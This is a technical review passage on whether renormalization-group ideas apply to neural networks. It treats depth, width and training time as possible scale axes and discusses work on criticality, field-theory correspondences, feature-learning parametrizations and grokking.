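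They conclude that both sides of the earlier dispute had assumed a particular training objective. A layer can perform renormalization if its objective rewards information about distant parts of the system, but training it to imitate the data does not generally make it do so.

Trained layers do sometimes resemble a coarse-graining step. In *Why Unsupervised Deep Networks Generalize*, de Mello Koch, de Mello Koch and de Mello Koch (2021) trained a restricted Boltzmann machine to compress a magnet of 80 × 80 atoms into 1,600 hidden units. They split its weights into patterns, each with a singular value that sets how strongly the machine passes that pattern on. The singular values closely matched those for averaging over overlapping blocks, although they chose the block size that gave the best match. The patterns with the largest singular values varied slowly across the grid, and dropping those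 with the smallest did not hurt performance. They report similar features in networks trained on handwritten digits, flowers and clouds.

These findings are compatible with the failure on dominoes. In a magnet, the patterns that explain most of the variation are also the large-scale ones, so imitation and renormalization select the same variables. With the spin pairs added, they select different ones. Treating the layers of a trained network as coarse-graining steps therefore requires evidence about both the data and the training objective. Mehta and Schwab themselves say that what is relevant for a classifier depends on the task, and the task may depend on fine detail.

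### How a signal changes with depth

*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (Roberts and Yaida, 2021, based on research with Boris Hanin) starts with random weights, which avoids the question of what training selects. *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?* (Roberts, 2021) explains the coarse-graining step. The step starts with the joint distribution of the signals in two successive layers and sums over the earlier layer, leaving the distribution of the later one. Repeating this removes the pixels, then the first layer, then the second. Roberts and his co-authors call the result "representation group flow" so that it has the same initials as renormalization group flow.

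Coarse-graining by layer differs from Kadanoff's procedure in that the next layer may have as many neurons as the one before it, so the description need not get smaller. The probabilities also refer to random draws of the weights, so the flow describes a family of networks with the same architecture, and any one network may depart from the average.

The simplest case is a network that uses the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose each layer has n neurons, and each weight is an independent random number with mean zero and variance C/n. A neuron in the next layer computes

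z′ᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ ReLU(zⱼ).

To find the variance of z′, square this sum and average over the weights. Products of two different weights average to zero, which leaves n terms, each equal to C/n times the average of ReLU(z)². The incoming signal z is equally likely to be positive or negative, so ReLU removes half of its mean square. If z has variance K, the next layer has variance

K′ = n × (C/n) × K/2 = (C/2) K.

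When C = 2, the variance stays the same at every layer. A slightly different value makes little difference at first but a large one over many layers:

| C | Factor per layer | After 10 layers | After 50 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.1 | 1.05 | 1.63 | 11.5 |

Whether the variance is irrelevant, marginal or relevant depends on C, just as it depended on the divisor for a sum of random variables. Choosing C = 2 corresponds to dividing by √2. An analyst who picks the wrong divisor for waiting times can recalculate because the waiting times haven't changed, but C is a property of the network, so a poor choice weakens or inflates the signal itself.

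The value of C also affects training, because corrections pass backwards through the same weights and their mean square changes by the same factor of C/2 per layer. With C = 1.9, it falls to 8% of its original value over 50 layers. Roberts calls a network critical when its initial weights prevent this exponential growth or decay.

Other nonlinear functions have different critical points, or none. Roberts and Yaida sort them into universality classes. The tanh function, which squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1, is in the same class as the sine function, while ReLU is in a class of functions that treat large and small signals alike. The sigmoid and softplus functions have no critical point. According to Roberts, two functions in the same class can differ in most of their details and still behave alike in deep layers, because only a few numbers describing their shape still matter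 there.

### What happens to two inputs

Keeping a signal's size constant does not guarantee that the network can still tell inputs apart. Let θ be the angle between the signals that two inputs produce in one layer, so that cos θ is 1 for signals in the same direction and 0 for signals at right angles. For a very wide ReLU network, a standard calculation gives the angle in the next layer:

cos θ′ = [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ] / π.

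If the signals start at right angles, their similarity cos θ rises to 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two, 0.87 after ten and about 0.99 after fifty. The formula does not contain C, so this happens even at the critical value, C = 2. A random ReLU network gradually makes all inputs look alike, but it does so slowly there, since the angle eventually shrinks in proportion to one over the depth rather than exponentially.

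Tanh networks have two phases. With small weights and random biases (constants added to each neuron's sum), the network is in the ordered phase, where any two inputs produce nearly the same signal after enough layers. With large weights, it is in the chaotic phase, where a tiny difference between two inputs grows until their signals are unrelated. Because tanh limits the size of the signal, chaos can erase the similarity between two photographs of the same cat without producing very large numbers. A ReLU network without biases has no chaotic phase in this sense. For C above 2, its signals grow without limit, but their directions still converge.

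In renormalization terms, a small difference between inputs is irrelevant in the ordered phase and relevant in the chaotic phase. Physicists usually welcome the loss of irrelevant detail because it produces universality, but a network that loses every difference between its inputs cannot classify them. Deep networks are therefore much easier to train near the boundary between the phases.

The distance from the boundary determines how deep a network can usefully be. If a difference shrinks by 5% per layer, it falls to about a third of its original size in 20 layers. At 1% per layer, this takes about 100 layers. The number of layers needed tends to infinity at the critical point, as does the distance over which atoms in a magnet influence each other at its critical temperature.

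### Why depth must be compared with width

The calculation for K assumed very wide layers, where the average of ReLU(z)² over the neurons always equals its expected value. In a layer with n neurons, this average fluctuates between random draws of the weights. These fluctuations matter because each layer passes them on to the next.

Let G be the variance of the signal in a layer given the particular weights drawn before it. The next layer's value is

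G′ = (C/n) Σⱼ ReLU(zⱼ)².

For a Gaussian signal with variance G, ReLU(z)² has mean G/2 and variance 5G²/4. Adding n such terms, each scaled by C/n, gives G′ a mean of CG/2 and a variance of 5C²G²/(4n). Each layer therefore multiplies the ratio E[G²]/E[G]² by 1 + 5/n, whatever the value of C. After L layers, the ratio is (1 + 5/n)^L, which is about 1 + 5L/n when the network is much wider than it is deep.

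For a network with 50 layers, the typical deviation of G from its average is about 16% of that average if the layers have 10,000 neurons, 53% if they have 1,000, and more than 300% if they have 100. With 100 neurons, most random draws give a very weak signal and a few give an enormous one, even when C is exactly 2. Tuning C controls the average over many networks but cannot ensure that a particular narrow, deep network behaves well.

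The same calculation shows how far the signal departs from a bell curve. Across random draws, the fourth cumulant divided by the squared variance is three times the amount by which the ratio exceeds 1, or about 15L/n. In the central limit theorem, this quantity halves at every step. Here, each layer adds about 15/n, so the departure grows with depth even though summing over many neurons within each layer suppresses it.

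Roberts calls these corrections relevant because they grow with depth. In a wide network the growth is linear, much slower than the exponential growth of a typical relevant coupling in physics. But even linear growth means that the ratio of depth to width, L/n, controls the theory, rather than width alone. A network with 1,000 neurons per layer is close to the infinitely wide limit if it has five layers, but not if it has 500.

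If width goes to infinity at a fixed depth, the depth-to-width ratio falls to zero, and Roberts argues that the network then behaves as though it weren't deep. Its features stay fixed during training. If the ratio is too large, fluctuations overwhelm the signal. He therefore expects successful networks to have a small but nonzero ratio, and the book's appendices give estimates of the best value for plain and residual networks.

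Roberts describes L/n as an "emergent scale or cutoff", and *Renormalization Redux* also treats the ratio as the cutoff of the flow. But the ratio is a control parameter. It indicates how strongly the neurons interact and whether an approximation based on wide layers will work, but it doesn't identify which neurons or features to remove.

### Grosvenor and Jefferson's field theory

Grosvenor and Jefferson developed a related theory in *The edge of chaos* (2021). They treat the layer number like time, so that neuron activity evolves from the input to the output as a physical system evolves from one moment to the next. This lets them use the same equations for ordinary layered networks and for recurrent networks, which apply the same weights repeatedly.

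Their starting approximation averages over very many neurons and reproduces the boundary between order and chaos. They locate this boundary with the Lyapunov exponent, the rate at which nearby trajectories separate. It is negative in the ordered phase, positive in the chaotic phase and zero at the boundary. They then calculate corrections as a series in depth divided by width, the same ratio that Roberts and Yaida found. The corrections change how many layers a signal survives, and so the estimate of how deep a trainable network can be.

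The mathematics of deep neural networks closely resembles that of a physical model with N interacting components. The variance of the network's weights corresponds to the interaction strength in the model. Physicists have studied this model for decades, and some of their results may apply to neural networks.

The two theories have the same critical point, and in both the ratio of depth to width matters, but depth plays a different role in each. For Roberts and Yaida, moving to the next layer is the renormalization step. For Grosvenor and Jefferson, it is more like moving to the next atom along a chain, and coarse-graining their system would require a separate step, such as merging neighbouring layers into blocks. So even a successful field theory of a deep network does not show that depth is the network's scale axis.

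### Training, residual connections and attention

All the recursions above assume that the weights are independent of one another and of the signal, but training destroys this independence. Products of different weights no longer average to zero, and a layer may amplify the features useful for its task while suppressing everything else. The factor C/2 therefore describes the layer at initialization but not after training.

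Roberts and Yaida extend their theory to training by calculating how the kernel changes when width is large but finite. This change is a form of feature learning, which Roberts reports is also relevant. The calculation starts from random weights and treats finite-width effects as small corrections, so it is least reliable for networks that change a lot in training. Roberts and Yaida checked their formulas numerically but left out the comparisons because they thought readers could easily run their own.

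The book also concentrates on plain layers, each of which replaces the signal from the one before. Most large networks now use residual connections, which add a layer's output to its input. For a random ReLU layer the two parts are uncorrelated, so their variances add:

K′ = K + (C/2) K = (1 + C/2) K.

No positive value of C keeps the variance constant across layers. With C = 2, it doubles at every layer and grows by a factor of about 10¹⁵ over 50 layers. Designers have to add a separate correction, such as dividing the variance of each layer's contribution by the number of layers, which reduces the growth over 50 layers to a factor of about 2.7.

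Transformers, the networks behind current language models, usually normalize the signal before each block of layers instead. In a simple untrained version, every block then adds the same amount of variance to the total. If the total starts at 1 and each block adds 1, the first block supplies half of the new total and the fiftieth only 2%. A late block therefore changes the description much less than an early one, so it would be misleading to count each layer as an equal step of coarse-graining; equal steps would be closer to doublings of depth. Residual connections also carry the original signal forward, so a late layer may receive details directly that a plain network would have to pass through every layer in between.

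Attention, which moves information between words in a transformer, adds a second direction in which detail can be lost. Greenspan and colleagues observe that language models track slowly changing context, such as topic and emotional tone, alongside grammar and word meanings. A block may summarize a long passage, losing detail along the text, while representing the meaning of the current word more precisely.

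Depth as a path from fine to coarse fits image classifiers best, because they end with a broad label. A language model ends with a probability for every possible next word, and the correct probabilities can depend on spelling, punctuation or a single digit much earlier in the text. Its last layers have to preserve or reconstruct that detail, so the coarse features of a transformer cannot be identified by layer number alone.

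## Width: expanding around the infinitely wide network

A random network becomes easier to describe as its layers get wider. At infinite width its outputs follow a Gaussian distribution, and theorists treat a network of finite width as that limit plus small corrections. The corrections shrink as fixed powers of the width, so width seems a natural scale for renormalization, but whether it can serve as one depends on how the initial weights and the learning rate change as the network grows.

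### The infinite-width limit

Take a network with one hidden layer of n neurons and a single output,

f(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ φ(hᵢ(x)),

where hᵢ(x) is the weighted sum that neuron i computes from the input, φ is the nonlinear function and wᵢ is the neuron's output weight. Before training, each wᵢ is an independent random number with mean zero and variance 1/n. The output is then a sum of n independent terms, so by the central limit theorem it is nearly Gaussian across random draws of the weights. The outputs at several inputs are also jointly Gaussian. A random function with this property is a Gaussian process, and if its mean is zero, the covariance K(x, x′) between its outputs at two inputs determines it completely. This covariance is a kernel too, but unlike the neural tangent kernel it describes only untrained networks.

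The rules for cumulants give the corrections at finite width. Each of the n terms contains a weight of typical size 1/√n, so its r-th cumulant is proportional to n^(−r/2). There are n of these cumulants, so their sum is proportional to n^(1 − r/2). The variance (r = 2) therefore doesn't depend on width, while the fourth-order term has a factor of 1/n and the sixth-order term a factor of 1/n². At a width of 1,000, these factors are 0.001 and 0.000001. The odd terms vanish because positive and negative weights are equally likely.

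Doubling the width multiplies the r-th term by 2^(1 − r/2), exactly as one renormalization step did for the waiting times. This happens because a random network with 2n neurons has the same output statistics as the sum of two independent n-neuron networks divided by √2. Merging the two networks keeps the sum of their outputs, discards the difference and rescales the result. Width is therefore a valid scale across a family of untrained networks with one hidden layer. Wider networks correspond to coarser scales, the Gaussian process is the fixed point, and the fourth-order term is irrelevant. Training breaks this construction because the neurons adapt to one another, so the two halves are no longer independent.

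Halverson, Maiti and Stoner (2020), in *Neural Networks and Quantum Field Theory*, checked these powers on three types of network with one hidden layer, using 100 batches of 100,000 random networks. The covariance was the same at every width, and the fourth-order averages differed from their Gaussian values by an amount proportional to 1/n. From the sixth-order averages, they subtracted the contributions of the lower orders. The remainder fell as 1/n² for two types of network until it dropped below the noise. For the third type, it was below the noise at every width.

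### A field theory of random networks

A field in physics assigns a number to every point in space, much as a network assigns an output to every possible input. Halverson and colleagues use this resemblance to match inputs to points in space and the network's output to the field. An infinitely wide network then corresponds to a free field, whose particles pass one another without interacting, and a network of finite width corresponds to a field with interactions.

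Physicists often describe an interacting field by adding a few simple terms to the free theory and fitting their coefficients to measurements. Halverson and colleagues did the same for networks. They measured the coefficient of the fourth-order term on some inputs, then used it to predict both fourth-order averages on new inputs and sixth-order averages. This coefficient alone gave an excellent fit, although they chose input ranges where such a simple correction works well.

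Width sets the strength of the coupling in this theory, but the couplings flow as the range of inputs changes, not as width changes. The interaction term adds up contributions from all inputs between −Λ and Λ, where Λ is a cutoff that the theorist chooses. In a greyscale image, Λ could limit how black or white a pixel may be. Predictions about mid-grey images should not depend on this limit, so the coupling has to change with Λ to compensate.

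In a ReLU network without biases, the covariance between the outputs at a distant input x and at a fixed input grows in proportion to |x|. The fourth-order correction multiplies four such covariances, which gives |x|⁴, and integrates over all d-dimensional inputs up to Λ, which gives Λ^(d+4). The fourth-order coupling must therefore shrink as Λ^(−(d+4)) to keep the prediction fixed. With one-dimensional inputs, doubling Λ divides this coupling by 32. Simulations with one, two and three input dimensions closely matched these exponents. The sixth-order coupling falls faster, by a factor of 128 per doubling for one-dimensional inputs.

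Halverson and colleagues call both couplings irrelevant because they shrink as Λ grows. The fourth-order term still has to stay in the theory, because without it the theory would describe an infinitely wide network. They compare this term to the interaction that makes the sky blue, which is also irrelevant but is the simplest term that makes neutral particles scatter light.

Erbin, Lahoche and Ousmane Samary (2021), in *Non-perturbative renormalization for the neural network-QFT correspondence*, object that this is not the usual kind of renormalization flow, because changing the range of inputs does not average over any variables. In physics, a limit on the size of the system belongs to the coarse end of the scale, and theorists use it as a temporary aid to calculation, while renormalization removes detail from the fine end. The objection is correct by the standards of the checklist, because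 Halverson and colleagues have couplings that change with a cutoff and observables that stay fixed, but no map that removes the finest variables.

### Passive and active flows

Erbin and colleagues propose two replacements, which they call passive and active. Both use a special activation function for which the covariance between two outputs depends only on the distance between the inputs:

K(x, x′) = σ² exp(−σ²|x − x′|² / 2d).

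σ sets the spread of the initial weights, and d is the number of input dimensions. The formula omits a constant from the output's bias. Outputs are strongly correlated only for inputs closer than about √(d/2)/σ. For one-dimensional inputs, this distance is 0.71 when σ = 1 and 0.07 when σ = 10, so a larger spread produces functions that vary over shorter distances.

The passive flow lowers the resolution of the inputs without changing the network. A computer stores each input to a limited number of decimal places, and the gap between neighbouring values acts like the spacing between atoms in a magnet. Any function of the inputs is a sum of waves with different wavelengths. Widening the gap removes the shortest waves, and averaging over them changes the couplings of the remaining waves. This scheme has variables to remove, an order for removing them, a removal map and a rescaling rule. Its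 scale is wavelength across the input space, and width again affects only the strength of the couplings.

Physicists normally know the fine description and calculate the coarse one. Erbin and colleagues have to work backwards, because the exact covariance already includes the effects of all the waves and is therefore part of the coarse description. Many fine descriptions lead to the same coarse behaviour, so the researchers can recover only a class of them.

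They also warn that the dimensions of real data may not be interchangeable the way directions in space are. The simplest interaction terms treat all input dimensions as interchangeable, but if one is a person's age and another is their income, rotating one into the other makes no sense.

The active flow keeps the resolution fixed and changes σ, so each point on it is a different family of random networks. Erbin and colleagues predict that the fourth-order coupling changes as a power of σ with exponent 4 − d, which is 3 for one-dimensional inputs. They simulated networks of ten widths between 2 and 1,000, and the fitted exponents ranged in magnitude from 2.92 to 3.04. Measuring the coupling at one value of σ is therefore enough to calculate it at any other value at the same width.

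The sign of the exponent depends on a rescaling convention. Doubling σ divides the coupling by about 8 in the simulations but multiplies it by 8 in the flow equation. The equation uses rescaled outputs, in units that change with σ, and this conversion contributes a factor of 64. The two exponents therefore describe the same interaction, despite their opposite signs.

The power law also has a simpler explanation. In this network, doubling σ has exactly the same effect as doubling every input and then doubling the output, apart from the output's bias. The active flow is therefore a change of units, or rescaling without coarse-graining. This explains why the prediction works even for a network with two neurons, where an expansion in powers of 1/n should fail. Erbin and colleagues find that dimensional analysis fixes the whole flow, and they compare changing σ to turning a thermostat. That makes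 σ a control parameter, and Greenspan and colleagues classify the variance of the initial weights the same way.

More recent work suggests that the analogy with physics has limits at finite width. In *Neural Network Field Theory at Finite Width*, Ferko and Mutchler (2026) find that finite networks generically violate at least one standard property of field theories, such as the independence of very distant measurements. Part of the reason is that a finite sum of ReLU neurons consists of straight pieces, whereas the path of a free quantum particle is jagged at every magnification. Reducing a free theory to finite width also often introduces non-local interactions of order 1/n, although Ferko and Mutchler know of no proof that it always does. The finite-width corrections to the infinite limit may therefore lack the locality that makes a magnet easy to coarse-grain.

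### Two ways to widen a trained network

These theories mostly describe untrained networks. To use width as a scale for trained ones, a researcher has to decide what else to change as the network gets wider. This choice determines whether the network's features still change during training.

A network with one input and one hidden layer is enough to show this. Write its output as

f(x) = n^(−a) Σᵢ vᵢ φ(uᵢx),

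where all the vᵢ and uᵢ start as random numbers with variance 1, and a is a number that the designer chooses. The derivation has four steps:

1. Train on one example x₀ with learning rate ε. Gradient descent changes uᵢ by −ε χ n^(−a) vᵢ φ′(uᵢx₀) x₀, where χ is the slope of the loss with respect to the output. The signal uᵢx inside each neuron therefore changes by an amount of order εn^(−a).
2. Each neuron's effect on the output carries another factor of n^(−a)vᵢ. Since vᵢ now appears squared, the random signs cancel and the n effects reinforce one another, giving a total of order εn^(1−2a). The changes in the vᵢ add an amount of the same order.
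3. For the network to learn at a speed that doesn't depend on width, this total must stay of order 1. The learning rate must therefore be proportional to n^(2a−1).
4. Putting this learning rate into the result of step 1 gives a change inside each neuron of order n^(a−1).

The two standard choices are a = 1/2, called the neural tangent parametrization, and a = 1, called the mean-field parametrization:

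| | a = 1/2 | a = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Factor in front of the sum | 1/√n | 1/n |
| Learning rate | Constant | Proportional to n |
| Typical size of the initial output | Constant | Proportional to 1/√n |
| Change inside each neuron | Proportional to 1/√n | Constant |
| Training at infinite width | Fixed kernel | Feature learning |

With a = 1/2, a network of 10,000 neurons can fit its data while the signal inside each neuron changes by only about 1%. The output still changes substantially because these small changes all shift it in the same direction. With a = 1, the signals inside the neurons change by roughly the same amount at any width.

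The two columns correspond to dividing a sum of random variables by √2 or by 2 each time the width doubles. Dividing by 2 removes the spread, as it did for the waiting times, so the initial output of the infinitely wide network is zero. The change inside each neuron is marginal when a = 1, but when a = 1/2 it shrinks by a factor of 1.41 per doubling and is irrelevant. Feature learning also fades for values of a between 1/2 and 1, but more slowly. When a is above 1, the changes inside the neurons grow without limit.

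Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, extend this analysis to deep networks. They consider a large class of rules for how initial weights and learning rates depend on width, excluding rules under which training blows up or has no effect. They prove that every remaining rule leads to either feature learning or training with a fixed kernel, but never both. The proof assumes that the network uses one of two smooth nonlinear functions and that the number of training steps doesn't grow with width. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) finds a similar split for adaptive optimizers, which adjust the step size for each parameter during training.

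The default settings in common software fall on the fixed-kernel side. Under these settings, training is stable only if the learning rate shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and the features then stop changing as the network widens. Yang and Hu propose the maximal update parametrization, which lets every layer change as much as it can without making training unstable. For one hidden layer, it is equivalent to choosing a = 1. In tests on a standard set of small images, the largest learning rate that worked fell in proportion to 1/n under the default settings but stayed the same under the maximal update parametrization.

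The difference is clear in pretraining, where a network learns features on one task and reuses them on another. If the kernel never changes, the pretrained features are no better for the second task than random ones. Yang and Hu tested this with a method that learns to represent words as lists of numbers. In the fixed-kernel limit, the representations of American cities and states were essentially random. With feature learning, cities and states separated into two groups, more cleanly as the network got wider. The infinitely wide feature-learning network also outperformed the finite ones on word analogies and on recognizing handwritten characters from a few examples.

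Width can be an axis for a family of trained networks only together with a rule for scaling the weights and the learning rate. The rule can't be identified from a single network with 1,000 neurons, because two rules can give the same settings at that width and different ones at 2,000. The claim that feature learning is irrelevant at large width is therefore about the rule as well as the network. For the same reason, a theory based on the Gaussian limit of untrained networks may not describe a very wide trained one.

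### How much the data matter

Some critics doubt that large-width theories can explain much about intelligent behaviour, because most of the theories' results would be the same for a network trained on meaningless data. The derivation above, for instance, used one training example, and almost any other would have given the same powers of n. If a behaviour appears only when a network learns from meaningful text or images, a result that also holds for meaningless data cannot explain it.

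Defenders accept this criticism of most work on fixed kernels but point out that mean-field theories include the data distribution and can describe networks of finite size. Critics reply that the distribution typically enters only through coarse summaries, such as its averages and variances. We can then use the theory to apply what we understand about the data to the network, but we have to understand the data first.

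The critics are right about the scaling laws. Whether feature learning fades or persists as the network widens depends on the rule used to widen it, whatever the features are. Which features the network learns depends on the data, as the separation of cities from states shows, and width provides no way to rank them. Even for a fixed kernel, the examples determine which modes have large eigenvalues. A developer can therefore use width to predict whether a small network's training will resemble a large one's, but needs a description of the data to predict what either will learn.

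### The width of a sparse autoencoder

Interpretability researchers also use "width" for the number of features in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. Unlike widening the network, enlarging the dictionary changes only the description of the system under study. Dictionary width therefore looks more like a resolution, as the splitting of the "scientist" feature suggested.

Greenspan and colleagues classify an autoencoder's width as a control parameter. If an analyst trains one autoencoder with 10,000 features and another with 20,000, each feature in the smaller dictionary is not necessarily a combination of features in the larger one. The two dictionaries may describe the same network at coarse and fine levels without any map from one description to the other.

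Greenspan and colleagues mention Matryoshka autoencoders as an attempt to deal with the mismatch between a dictionary's size and the network's own scales. This method trains a series of nested dictionaries together and requires each smaller dictionary to reconstruct the network's activity without help from the larger ones. An analyst can then drop the outermost features and still have a usable description, which supplies both an ordering and a removal map. This only partly solves the problem, because the analyst still chooses the sizes of the nested dictionaries and the mismatch can remain.

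## Training time: structure added from coarse to fine

A network learns some patterns in its data before others, so training time can provide an ordering within a single network, which width does not. If training runs from coarse to fine, as the 2025 roadmap proposed, coarse-graining corresponds to running training backwards.

### A moving threshold

In the lazy regime, the error in each mode shrinks independently at a rate of ηλ times the remaining error, where η is the learning rate and λ is the mode's eigenvalue. After time t, a fraction e^(−ηλt) of the initial error is left. This fraction is 0.005% if λ is ten times 1/(ηt), and 90% if λ is a tenth of it. So 1/(ηt) is a threshold between modes that the network has learned and modes that it hasn't, and it falls as training continues.

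Suppose the eigenvalues follow the power law λ = 1/k², where k is the mode number, and η is 1. The threshold then lies at mode 10 after a time of 100 and at mode 20 after a time of 400:

| Mode number | Error left at t = 100 | Error left at t = 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.8% | Less than 0.001% |
| 10 | 37% | 1.8% |
| 20 | 78% | 37% |
| 40 | 94% | 78% |

From the second row on, each number in the last column equals the number one row up in the middle column. Going back from t = 400 to t = 100 removes roughly modes 11 to 20, and doubling the remaining mode numbers then restores the original profile. So training time has a rescaling rule here, but the rule depends on the power law, like that of Peraza Coppola and colleagues.

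This flow differs from ordinary renormalization in two ways. First, the threshold is soft, since the eigenvalues of two modes have to differ by a factor of about 58 for one to have 5% of its error left while the other still has 95%. Second, the modes don't interact, so removing some doesn't affect the rest, and there are no changing couplings to follow.

### Coarse-graining a trained network

Halverson and colleagues matched a collection of random networks to a field theory. *Bayesian RG Flow in Neural Network Field Theories* (Howard, Klinger and colleagues, 2024, published in 2025) extends this to trained networks. The paper treats the random initial weights as a Bayesian prior, a distribution that represents what is known before seeing any data. It treats the trained weights as draws from the updated distribution, or posterior. Each step of training changes the distribution and therefore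 the matching field theory. The untrained theory contains almost no information about the target, so the paper places it at the coarse end (IR) and the trained theory at the fine end (UV).

The flow back starts from the trained network:

1. Calculate each parameter's Fisher information (its effect on the network's predictions).
2. Choose a cutoff and replace every parameter below it with a fresh random draw from the initial distribution.
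3. Raise the cutoff and repeat.

When the cutoff is high enough, every parameter is random again, as it was before training. Howard and colleagues say that the procedure approximately reverses training. The start and end states match, but the intermediate states may differ, because the procedure resets parameters in order of their final importance, which need not be the order in which training set them.

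The framework applies to any architecture, but the worked examples are much narrower. The first is an infinitely wide network of any depth with a squared-error loss. Howard and colleagues keep every layer except the last at its random initial distribution, which rules out feature learning, and assume that the trained weights of the last layer follow a narrow Gaussian. The outputs then remain Gaussian throughout the flow, which reduces to changes in their mean and covariance.

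The second case has one infinitely wide layer of cosine neurons, chosen because the random network matches a standard free field with mass m. A wave with wavenumber p has variance proportional to σ²/(p² + m²), where σ² depends on the output weights. Coarse-graining changes only σ². Howard and colleagues absorb this change by rescaling the field or, equivalently, by changing the limit on the wavenumber. If σ² grows, the limit falls, as it does when physicists average over short waves.

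That equivalence has limited value because changing σ² multiplies the variance of long and short waves by the same factor. The calculation also treats the trained output weights as independent of the random hidden layer, so the average output is zero at every input even after training. It therefore cannot show how a network loses the details of a function it has learned.

In the third case, Howard and colleagues trained an ensemble of ReLU networks, with a last hidden layer of about 2,000 neurons, to reproduce a quadratic function of two variables. As they raised the cutoff, the average loss barely changed until the cutoff reached a critical value. The loss then rose steeply, and the networks' outputs began to spread out. Many parameters could therefore return to random values with little effect on the loss. The experiment didn't test whether a partly reset network resembles a checkpoint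 (a saved copy) from earlier in training.

Howard and colleagues also found that relevant and irrelevant parameters usually become distinguishable only near the end of training, once the loss has settled. In networks that show grokking, the ranking of parameters by relevance isn't stable until after the jump in performance. The method can therefore be used to simplify a finished network, but a ranking from an early checkpoint may be a poor predictor of which parameters will matter later.

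### Learning in steps

Feature learning makes the threshold sharper, most clearly in a deep linear network, which has several layers but no nonlinear function between them. Such a network can represent only what a single linear layer can, but it learns differently because its layers have to change together.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the case of one hidden layer. They split the correlations between inputs and outputs into modes, each with a singular value s that measures how strong the relationship is in the data. Let a be the strength with which the first layer transmits a mode, and b the strength with which the second does. The network's response in that mode is ab, and learning is complete when ab = s. For uncorrelated inputs and a suitable starting point, gradient descent gives

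da/dt = b(s − ab) and db/dt = a(s − ab),

in units where the learning rate is 1. If a and b start equal, the response u = ab obeys

du/dt = 2u(s − u).

The factor of u makes learning slow at first, because each layer learns little about a mode while the other barely transmits it. With a fixed kernel, by contrast, learning is fastest at the start, when the error is largest. The response here stays near zero for a long time, then rises quickly and levels off at s. Starting from u₀, it reaches half its final strength after a time of about ln(s/u₀)/(2s), so the network learns stronger modes first.

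If two modes have strengths of 1 and 0.5 and both start at one millionth, the stronger mode is 10% learned at t = 5.8 and 90% learned at t = 8.0. At t = 8.0 the weaker mode is only 0.6% learned, and it doesn't reach 10% until t = 10.9, so there is a plateau in between. With a fixed kernel and eigenvalues of 1 and 0.5, the weaker mode would be 68% learned when the stronger one reached 90%.

Saxe and colleagues tested the formula on 32 items, each described by 1,000 features generated from a branching tree, so that items on nearby branches shared more features. Networks that started from small random weights followed the predicted curves closely. A network with tanh neurons behaved similarly, though Saxe and colleagues warn that this similarity probably depends on the problem. According to *Neural networks* (2023), later work used deep linear networks to reproduce the way children learn broad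 categories before narrower ones.

In the same theory, training time determines how many modes the network has learned so far, starting with the strongest, and width sets the maximum. If the hidden layer has ten neurons and the data contain thirty modes, the only stable outcome is a network that has learned the ten strongest.

### Grokking and phase transitions

*Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) compares the sudden improvement in grokking to water vapour condensing. In a first-order transition such as condensation, the system moves between two distinct states, and droplets of the new state can coexist with the old one. In a second-order transition, such as a magnet losing its magnetization as it warms, the system changes continuously.

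In Rubin and colleagues' first task, the inputs have 150 random components and the target depends on only one hidden direction. If z is the input's component along that direction, the target is z − 0.3(z³ − 3z), a linear part plus a smaller cubic part. The researchers trained 200 networks with noise until the distribution of weights reached equilibrium. They measured how closely each neuron's weights aligned with the hidden direction, and how much of the linear and cubic parts the networks had learned.

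At high noise, the neurons' alignments with the hidden direction fluctuate around zero, and the networks learn mainly the linear part. The theory predicts that below a critical noise level, some neurons align almost fully while others stay near zero. In the experiments, the networks began to learn the cubic part at about the predicted noise level, and the change became sharper as the researchers scaled up the networks and datasets together.

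Rubin and colleagues estimate that a fixed kernel would need about 500,000 examples to learn the cubic part, because it treats all cubic patterns in 150 dimensions as equally likely. Their networks, which learned the hidden direction from the easy linear part and reused it for the cubic one, needed 3,000. Learning one mode made another much easier, which is hard to describe with a fixed list of modes. Rubin and colleagues add that proving a general advantage would take further work.

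The second task is addition modulo a prime. Here Rubin and colleagues solved the theory's equations numerically and checked that the result was consistent with published experiments. As the noise falls, the solution passes through a mixed phase in which the error shrinks by 30% over a narrow range.

Rubin and colleagues study networks at equilibrium, so these transitions occur as the noise, the width or the number of examples changes, not over training time. To connect them with the delay seen in practice, they ran a separate experiment on the first type of task with only 600 examples and a larger cubic part. Reducing the width from 2,800 neurons to 700 took the networks through the transition. At a width of 700, the error on new inputs stayed flat or rose slightly for a long time, then fell sharply. They conclude that first-order transitions are a potential mechanism for grokking, which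 is a weaker claim than the paper's title suggests.

Other researchers disagree about the type of transition. Chen and colleagues analyse grokking with the mathematics of continuous transitions. Even its date depends on the measurement: in their 30 main runs, the variation in total weight size between runs peaked at epoch 118, accuracy on new examples rose fastest at epoch 145, and the runs reached 99% accuracy between epochs 170 and 182. (An epoch is one pass through the training data.)

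In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on small transformers that added numbers modulo different primes. They varied the share of examples used for training and measured the networks' internal activity late in training. As the prime increased, the differences between runs near the transition grew as a power law instead of levelling off, which counts against a gradual change. At the two largest primes, one statistic pointed to a first-order transition, but the runs did not split into two groups, as would be expected if two states coexisted, and Bi and colleagues leave the question open.

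### What sudden changes do to a smooth flow

In physics, the couplings normally flow smoothly even when the system has a phase transition. Two systems with almost identical couplings, one on each side of the transition, drift apart a little at each coarse-graining step and end at different fixed points. The final behaviour therefore jumps as the temperature changes, but no single step produces the jump. If training time is the scale, neighbouring checkpoints should likewise differ only by a thin band of detail.

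The steps in which a deep linear network learns are compatible with this picture. Each step adds a mode at a finite speed, and removing the modes in reverse order gives a coarser version of the same function.

Grokking is a more serious problem. Before its test accuracy jumps, a network trained on modular addition has already memorized its training examples. The memorized answers contain, if anything, more detail than the rule for addition. Going back through the jump therefore replaces one solution with another instead of coarse-graining it. The change may be less abrupt inside the network, since Chen and colleagues cite earlier work that tracks the general solution with measures that change continuously.

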